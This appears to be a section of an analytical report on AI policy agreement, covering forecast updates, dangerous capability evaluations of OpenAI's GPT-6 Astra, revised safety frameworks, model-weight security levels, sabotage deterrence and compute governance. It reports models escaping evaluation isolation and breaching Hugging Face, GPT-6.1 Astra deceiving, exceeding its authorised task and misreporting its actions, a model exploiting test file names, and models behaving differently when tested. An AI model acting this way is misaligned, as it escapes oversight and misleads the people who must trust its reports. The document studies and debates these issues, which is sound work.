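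Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved earlier by about a year and a half.

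They made these changes mainly because of progress in programming, several months before the mathematical results of November. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now estimated every four. In a later update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027* and shortened its timelines slightly again. It also noted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that a survey measure of how much the public thought about AI had not risen as predicted.

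In November, Kokotajlo estimated that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, so he probably no longer shares the joint essay's forecast for early 2029, which he had barely accepted. Agreement on this forecast lasted about a year at most.

The agreement on policy has held up better. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still named transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement. In November they still treated alignment as one of several defences and wanted *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation has worked on more demanding proposals, including ways to slow frontier AI by reducing the compute available for it. These proposals do not contradict the shared list, but they go well beyond what Narayanan and Kapoor support.

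In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor warned that even the easy measures would be very hard to put into practice, and that if those failed there was little hope for radical ones. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete action from the US federal government on the measures both sides support. They blamed this on the government being bad at ordinary policymaking, which would be an obstacle even if everyone made the same forecasts.

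## Dangerous capability evaluations

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities may have wider support than any other measure in AI strategy. In the 2023 survey, 98% of the experts wanted AGI labs to do it, and the joint statement, which has six authors, called for regular safety evaluations. But the joint statement left open what should happen after a bad result, and Schuett and colleagues listed the same question as unanswered.

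In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the company's highest danger threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of the month, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on tests of its behavior.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm with an AI model and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A criminal or a hostile state could use it to break into well-defended systems, or it could attack a system without anyone asking it to. The catastrophes OpenAI considers include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI's staff ask whether Astra would reduce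 the expertise, time or money an attacker needs.

The evaluators then need a task that can stand in for the threat. In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra also had the source code and ordinary debugging tools. The experts watched for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, because they wanted to know how far it could get alone.

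A weak result might only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly or that it refused to help, so evaluators also work on *elicitation*, which means bringing out the model's full ability. In the browser test, Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

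Whether a model crosses a threshold for concern can depend on how evaluators elicit its capabilities. One of the biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

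| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge for making biological weapons | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Most of these thresholds are based on human experts' scores. In virology, for example, 36 specialists averaged 22%, and a score of about 31% would put someone in the top fifth of them. The thresholds that lead to a decision, however, describe what a model could do in the world, and OpenAI's staff have to judge from the test scores whether a model fits the description. After adjusting for refusals, they found that Astra passed three of the four thresholds in the table, so they treated it as "High" in biology, meaning that it might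 give a novice real help in creating a known threat.

The one level above High is called "Critical". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's rules require safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and management decides.

### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

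In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI rated the model Critical, though it could have defended a lower rating of High by citing these results or by arguing that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems.

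In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of concerns about cyberattacks.

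During internal cyber evaluations, some of OpenAI's other models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the breach and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

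OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version with stronger refusals and automatic monitors, which the company warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Crossing the highest threshold therefore delayed the model and restricted one of its abilities, but did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

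### Why people with different forecasts want tests

People who fear an AI takeover want dangerous capability evaluations to provide early warning. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence of whether the risk is real. Security officials want to know which models could help an attacker before attackers can use them. Testing also appeals to people who are wary of regulation, because a company can test its own models without needing a licence to build them.

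These reasons can all be true at once, like the reasons for protecting an endangered species. The same test can provide one person with a warning of danger and another with the evidence they asked for. The agreement is therefore not spurious in Mongin's sense, at least while it concerns only whether to run the test.

Agreement is weaker on whether a failed test should stop a release. Someone who fears AI takeover has good reason to want a failed test to stop both the release and further training, since a capable model could do harm before any customer uses it. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

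Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI from spreading, so a rule that automatically blocked release would be hard to reconcile with their views. They would object less to publishing the result and strengthening society's defences. A security official worried about misuse may be satisfied with controlling who can use the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. Someone who supports testing as an alternative to licensing would lose much of what they wanted if a failed test allowed a government to forbid the release.

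Forecasts matter as well. Suppose that holding back a model is worth the cost if there is more than a 2% chance that it is dangerous. One person puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 20%. They agree on a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, the first person's probability rises to

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%,

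which is still too low to justify holding the model back. If the model passes, the second person's probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%,

which is still too high to release it. Both people supported the test, but neither would change their decision whatever the result.

A better test might flag 95% of dangerous models and only 1% of safe ones. The first person would then put the probability that a flagged model is dangerous at 8.7%, and the second would put the probability for a model that passed at 1.2%. Both would hold back a flagged model and release one that passed. So agreement on testing can produce agreement on releases, but only if the tests are accurate and both people accept that they are. The sceptic needs a test with few false alarms, while the worried person needs one that misses very few dangerous models.

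### If-then commitments and their revisions

Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out much of the current approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They proposed testing whether a model could cause severe harm and, in separate "alignment evaluations", whether it tended to use its abilities harmfully. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, how closely to guard it and what to tell outsiders.

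Companies soon turned this into *if-then commitments*, promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree to such a promise. Someone who expects it in 2060 can accept the same rule as someone who expects it in 2027. But this also makes the original agreement weak evidence, since a person who thinks the condition is decades away expects the promise to require nothing of them for a long time. The commitments became more informative in 2025 and 2026, as models approached the thresholds and companies had to decide which commitments to keep.

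| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fall behind | Looser |
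| August 2026 | OpenAI extends monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training | Tighter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI brings in outside assessors | Tighter |

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of risk. It barred the company from releasing a model still rated High after safeguards, and from further developing one still rated Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels. Decisions under it depend mainly on whether the safeguards are sufficient, which gives management more room for judgement.

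The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects that argument and points to the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Whether AI can become that persuasive is one of the cruxes between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, so both sides had reason to want the test. A few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

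*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another analysis of the 2025 version, observes that OpenAI had also not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required safeguards during development but left their content for later, so the commitment for Critical models was largely nominal until the summer of 2026. Sixteen months after the framework's release, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and had to work out the details while developing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

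Anthropic's change went further. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training whenever its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In the third version, from February 2026, it no longer promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described, and OpenAI's exception for a rival's unsafe release rests on similar reasoning.

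But companies have tightened the precautions they take while they continue development. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Together the revisions suggest that companies are more willing to adopt safeguards than to commit in advance to stopping.

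### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions.

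Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) responds to the suspicion that this was a publicity stunt, meant to make OpenAI's products look powerful by calling them dangerous. It argues that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI would have noticed.

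The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence that a test can change a costly decision. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments based on dangerous capabilities, because the model failed alignment evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had crossed the highest capability threshold for cyberattacks, because OpenAI judged the model well enough behaved and the safeguards strong enough. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to use both capability and alignment evaluations, and in these two cases the alignment evaluations made the difference between release and cancellation.

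The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also a modest standard, because a new model could do better than its predecessor and still be unsafe. Jackson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

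The cancellation is also weak evidence about OpenAI's forecasts. A company that thought catastrophe very unlikely could still refuse to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, because customers would not want one. OpenAI has given up only this release, and it intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

### Objections to relying on tests

Critics object that benchmarks measure real danger poorly, and OpenAI's own results partly support this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one that it recalled from the following year. OpenAI also retired a protein-design test after finding that some early versions of a model could infer from the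 name of a file setting how many answers were correct.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can answer this objection well. OpenAI built a test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor and discovered two unknown flaws. A working attack on a real browser is also direct evidence that a model can attack browsers. Biology is harder because no responsible tester will have a model help make a dangerous pathogen. In one of OpenAI's tests of Critical ability, the model must predict the evolution of viruses that infect only bacteria, and OpenAI set the threshold partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. The objection is therefore stronger for biological weapons, which are among the main reasons for testing.

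Another problem is that a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out more. If its experts had stopped the browser test after a day, they would have missed the working attack that Astra produced five hours later. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

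Developers can allow for this by acting before they are certain, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened security because it could not rule out Critical ability. That works when a model is close to a threshold, but a company that did this for every conceivable danger could never release anything, so at some point it has to accept a negative result. For example, OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the High level for speeding up AI research, although Astra solved 78% of a set of bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect danger to follow soon after AI automates AI research, so for them a mistake about that result could matter more than one about browsers.

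Some people think testing lends respectability to companies that intend to keep scaling up whatever happens. A company can publish a long safety report, describe the model as the most dangerous it has built, and release the model the same day. Testing can also cause harm directly, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 and the Hugging Face breach later confirmed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models involved ran with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could see their full cyber abilities. Thorough elicitation therefore adds to the risk being measured unless the models are isolated well enough.

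Supporters reply that companies would probably build the same models without the tests, and release them with fewer restrictions. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision supports this, since the model would presumably have gone on sale in October if it had not been tested. How convincing the reply is depends on what one thinks the alternative to testing is. Testing is clearly better than untested development. But someone who believes that a halt is achievable, and that the comfort of testing makes a halt less likely, could reasonably think that testing does more harm than good. There is therefore sign uncertainty about testing, even though nearly everyone endorses it.

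The last objection is that nobody is bound to act. Management makes the final decision at OpenAI, and it can revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Each company was judging its own models while preparing to go public. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but calls relying on any private company for such decisions negligent and naive. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe to release. A reader of the article replied that only the company that made the model could decide.

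Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that OpenAI acted twice in two months and that published thresholds make it embarrassing not to act. Outside assessors should make a bad result harder to ignore. These pressures are weakest for companies that are behind, which have the most to gain from skipping a delay. OpenAI wants public institutions to carry out evaluations before release and has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Laws now impose some duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, but these are much weaker than a requirement to act on the results.

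### Which parts of the agreement are substantive

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind substantively agree on running the tests. Their early frameworks all covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous action by AI, and tied testing to stages of a model's development. OpenAI now also agrees to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and has accepted weeks of delay and used a large amount of computing power to do so. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can support all of this because of the danger from hackers and biological weapons alone.

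Agreement that a failed test should stop a release is still mostly in name only. People who endorse the idea have not settled how bad a result must be, whether good safeguards would allow a release anyway, or who decides. Companies have made their promises to stop more conditional as their models approached the thresholds. A company may still choose to stop, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision covered one model and relied on tests OpenAI ran itself, and a rival with the same results would have been free to go ahead.

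## Securing model weights against theft

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous abilities because it controlled the weights. Anyone with a copy could run the model on their own chips, where OpenAI could not monitor their requests or close their account. They could also train the refusals out of it, using a tiny fraction of the computing power used to build it. OpenAI might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy, and it could not recall the stolen copy.

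Most of the precautions in if-then commitments depend on the company keeping the weights to itself. Shelving a model that failed its tests does little good if a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service already has it.

### Defences graded by attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. These levels are the usual measure of how secure model weights are.

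| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular. Irregular is the security company that later tested Astra, and its chief executive co-wrote the report.

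Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, so a developer still has to work out which defences would stop them. Nevo and colleagues recommended preliminary benchmarks for each level. The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), still in its first revision, gives a detailed standard for the top level. It defines SL5 as security that could "plausibly" defeat the best-resourced state attackers, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, so even SL5 does not guarantee protection against them.

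Leading companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Someone who supports "strong security" therefore has no easy way to check whether a company has it. The speaker adds that developers at the time sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, though they were moving towards keeping them only in data centres.

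Incidents in 2026 give only indirect evidence. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered reports that outsiders had used Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the weights, because the company can cut off access once it finds out.

AI is also making attackers stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards, and an error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. If a small group can rent or steal agents this capable, defences that would have stopped it in 2024 may no longer be enough.

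### What the Anthropic intrusion reached

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The company was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for and report security flaws, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

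Anthropic maintains that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers then turned to commercial products that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12 hours cover only this second, successful search.

| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
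|---|---|
| Salaries and job offers | Model weights |
| Meeting transcripts | Source code |
| Slack messages about advanced models | Messages from customers to Claude |
| Business contacts and basic account records | Claude's replies |

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral responds that it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment appears in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

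The failed direct attempts are mildly reassuring about Anthropic's own software. They are weak evidence of how that software would hold up against a state, which could spend years trying, recruit an employee and ignore the programme's rules. A hostile intruder would also have used the salary records and messages to work out whom to bribe or impersonate next.

The Slack messages also matter because they may contain *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design knowledge that make better models possible, which are the subject of a follow-up report by RAND. A rival that learns how to build a model may not need to steal it. A company can gather its weights in a few places and guard them, but insights are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Nobody has reported that Cathedral found a valuable technique, but it did get into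 one of the places where researchers discuss them.

### What secure weights protect

People have several compatible reasons to want secure weights. Someone who worries about criminals wants to keep them from getting a hacking tool. A security official wants to stop a rival state from using espionage to get a model that an American company spent a fortune developing. Someone who fears an AI takeover wants the model to stay where its developer can monitor it and turn it off, and defences against theft might also catch a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

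The first of these reasons doesn't depend on assigning a high probability to catastrophe. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can still want to protect a valuable product from thieves.

Security could also help with a later agreement to slow down. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable models, a third party that had stolen the best existing one would be outside the agreement and could keep improving the model or use it to speed up research. Each side might also suspect the other of having a stolen copy. Weak security undermines a unilateral slowdown too, because a company that pauses to make its model safer gains nothing if a less careful rival steals the model and continues developing it.

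In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027, and the race between the two countries intensifies. One might therefore expect the group that published the scenario to be among the strongest supporters of security that can withstand state attackers.

### Two ways state-proof security could backfire

The AI Futures Project is unsure whether building SL5 data centres is a good idea. Marsh's guest post for the group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, lists it among five policies that might do more harm than good. Marsh is more confident about other measures, including a congressional committee on AGI and some chip policies. The post gives only Marsh's views, but most of the group's staff tentatively agree with it. This may help explain why weight security is missing from the joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*,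 though neither text gives that as the reason.

Marsh does not doubt that SL5 would greatly reduce theft. The first worry is that SL5 would also hide progress, since "bad security is kind of like transparency". To keep out a determined state, a company has to limit who knows about its best models, isolate their networks and vet the people who work on them. Fewer employees could then warn the public, and fewer outside researchers could examine the models. If AI began to improve itself rapidly inside such a company, a danger that worried all six people who wrote the joint statement, governments might learn of it too late.

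But leaks are a poor form of transparency. A spy who steals weights tells their own government, which has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so bad security best informs the people most likely to misuse what they learn. The public and the developer's own government may learn nothing. They would learn more if companies were required to report what their models can do, and companies can do that without letting anyone copy the weights.

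A numerical example shows how people's forecasts could determine whether they support SL5. Suppose it cuts the chance of a catastrophe involving stolen weights by 2 percentage points. If a rapid intelligence explosion is possible, the added secrecy also raises the chance of a different catastrophe by 5 points. Let x be the probability that such an explosion is possible. The net reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

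2 − 5x,

which is positive only if x is below 40%. If Erdil and Kokotajlo used their forecasts of an explosion within three years for x, Erdil (at most 20%) would support SL5 and Kokotajlo (above 50%) would oppose it.

The effects in this example are invented, and neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo has endorsed the conclusion. A stolen model might also be more dangerous in a world where explosions are possible, which would make security more valuable to Kokotajlo. That is a good reason to be unsure about SL5 rather than oppose it. Still, the example shows that someone who is more concerned about AI need not be more supportive of security. A strict reporting rule might solve this problem. If it cut the harm from secrecy from 5 points to 1, the net effect would be 2 − x, which is positive at any probability.

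Marsh's second worry is that security makes racing more rewarding. A developer that expects rivals to steal its models quickly has less reason to pay for the next advance. Suppose the advance costs 50 units and is worth 100 if the developer keeps its lead, but only 20 if a rival steals the model. With an 80% chance of theft, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, so the developer would expect to lose money. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected value rises to 92 and the developer goes ahead.

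This calculation leaves out the rival, which can no longer catch up by stealing the weights. It might spend more on its own research or give up, so better security could speed up or slow down the race as a whole. A secure lead also gives the developer time. A company 12 months ahead can work on safety for six months and still be in front, which it could not do if its model had just been stolen. Marsh accepts that a larger American lead could allow more safety work, but also fears that it could make the United States less interested in a deal with China.

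Companies' current behavior is some evidence against the second worry. They have invested enormous sums in new models without publicly showing that they could stop a state from stealing them, so fear of theft is evidently not holding them back much. Commercial developers can earn back much of their spending before a thief catches up. Governments may respond more strongly, because a government that wants a lasting military advantage gets little from a lead its rival can steal.

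### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal depends on rival states being able to damage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that a state would fear a rival close to superintelligence because the rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, the threatened state has reason to stop the project first. It could secretly corrupt a training run. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the more drastic options as launching cyberattacks on data centres or striking their power supply. If every major power knows that a bid for dominance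 will provoke sabotage, none has much reason to attempt one.

This implies an unusual standard of security. Terrorists and criminals must be unable to steal the weights, because threats do not reliably deter them. But a rival superpower must be able to see roughly how far a project has got and to disable it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) calls state-proof security a "remarkably daunting task" and considers it much less important than reaching SL3 or SL4. The plan also calls for openness about data centres, and for building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

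Protecting a model from theft is hard to separate in practice from protecting it from sabotage, although a state could in principle secure its weights against copying and leave the building exposed. A network isolated well enough to keep out spies is also harder to sabotage remotely, and the secrecy around it hides the progress that a rival would need to see. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how states would react, a government that began moving its best models into a sealed SL5 site might provoke an attack before the site was finished.

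Readers of Hendrycks's post doubted that the threat would work. One argued that any state serious about getting superintelligence first would put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks, leaving outsiders unable to tell whether the project was years behind or about to succeed. Another objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than weeks, and that an attacker would have dozens of large data centres to hit.

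Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that states are likely to make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. Their reply is plausible as a forecast of how states would behave. But stability requires each side to accept that the other can wreck its most valuable project, and a state that doubts its rival's restraint has a strong motive to harden its sites. Marsh expects preparations for sabotage to cause such hardening, and possibly a preventive attack.

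### Open weights and short leads

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can then study a model, adapt it and run it without depending on a company that might raise its prices or withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wide access, as protection against attackers and concentrated power. Opponents answer that developers cannot take back published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards trained into the model.

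A person can favour open weights and still object to theft, because a thief keeps the weights for private advantage and the public gets none of the benefits. But people who expect good results from open models will see less danger in a stolen one. They may think SL5's benefit is well below its cost, and they have particular reason to dislike how it concentrates knowledge.

The other difficulty is that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by only months. If the gap is six months, a criminal who fails to steal a model today can download a comparable one six months later, so even perfect security delays that misuse by six months at most. It would be hard to justify years of costly construction for that delay alone.

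A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Six months of that work could make the eventual open-weight model much less useful to attackers. If a criminal group had stolen the weights on the first day, the defenders would have had no head start.

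How long security can delay others also depends on what the developers of open models do. Open models could fall further behind the leading closed models if their developers ran short of chips or began to withhold their most dangerous models. They could also catch up, which would leave little reason to steal weights. If a slowdown did not include these developers, they would soon catch up with the models it was meant to hold back, however well everyone else guarded their weights.

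### Basic security and state-proof secrecy

These disputes are mostly about SL5, and few people oppose cheaper precautions. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves those systems. If the weights fill a terabyte and the only outbound connection carries a megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The Cathedral intrusion is a reason to also check what ordinary business software can reach.

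Basic security doesn't require a company to conceal how capable its models are, so Marsh's first worry barely applies. The second is also weaker, because a state could still steal the weights and a lead would remain insecure. Hendrycks and his co-authors want protection against criminals and insiders. Supporters of open weights have little reason to object, since developers would remain free to publish their models. Under the threshold rule, basic security is worthwhile at almost any forecast because it costs little and has no obvious side effects, so a change in timelines should not alter the decision.

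| | Basic security (up to SL3) | State-proof security (SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Criminals and most insiders | Most attempts by the strongest states |
| Cost | Modest for a leading developer | Very high, with slower research |
| Effect on outsiders' knowledge | Small | Potentially large |
| Marsh | Raises no objection | Unsure whether it helps |
| Hendrycks | A priority | Much less crucial |

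It is harder to tell whether people agree on SL4. Hendrycks considers both SL3 and SL4 worth having, and Marsh doubts only SL5. But a developer at SL4 should be able to resist the routine operations of leading state hackers, which requires much of the isolation and vetting that makes SL5 expensive and secretive. People who agree that companies should "secure the weights" could therefore start to disagree well before anyone proposes a sealed data centre.

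## Compute governance and the views that reject it

Securing one company's weights does not stop another company from training a similar model. A government that wants to know or influence who is training powerful models has to look at what developers need before they can train one. *Compute governance* is the attempt to steer AI development through chips and data centres. Muehlhauser's 2023 list included several forms of it, but the joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* includes none. Compute governance also has more open opponents than testing or security.

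### Why chips look governable

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which uses so much power that it is hard to hide. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. And very few firms can design the best chips, fabricate them or build the machines that print their circuits, so regulating a handful of companies covers nearly the whole supply.

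According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can let governments track who is developing and using advanced AI (*visibility*) and influence who builds which systems and when (*allocation*). Visibility is much easier to support. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology might want the government to know where the large data centres are, as it knows where the power stations are, without wanting it to decide who may build a data centre.

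Two of the four properties are weaker than they look. Cloud computing lets a company use chips in another country without possessing them, so refusing to sell a company chips may not keep it from using them. And officials can precisely count the operations used to train a model without learning how dangerous the model is.

### Four levers and their legal state

| Lever | Purpose | Legal state in early December 2026 |
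|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Deciding which models carry extra duties | In force in the EU (10²⁵ operations) and California (10²⁶) |
| Chip registry | Knowing who owns advanced chips and where they are | A proposal |
| On-chip verification | Checking where a chip is or what it is doing | A bill before the US Congress |
| Export controls | Deciding who can buy or rent chips | In force in the US, and tighter since 19 November |

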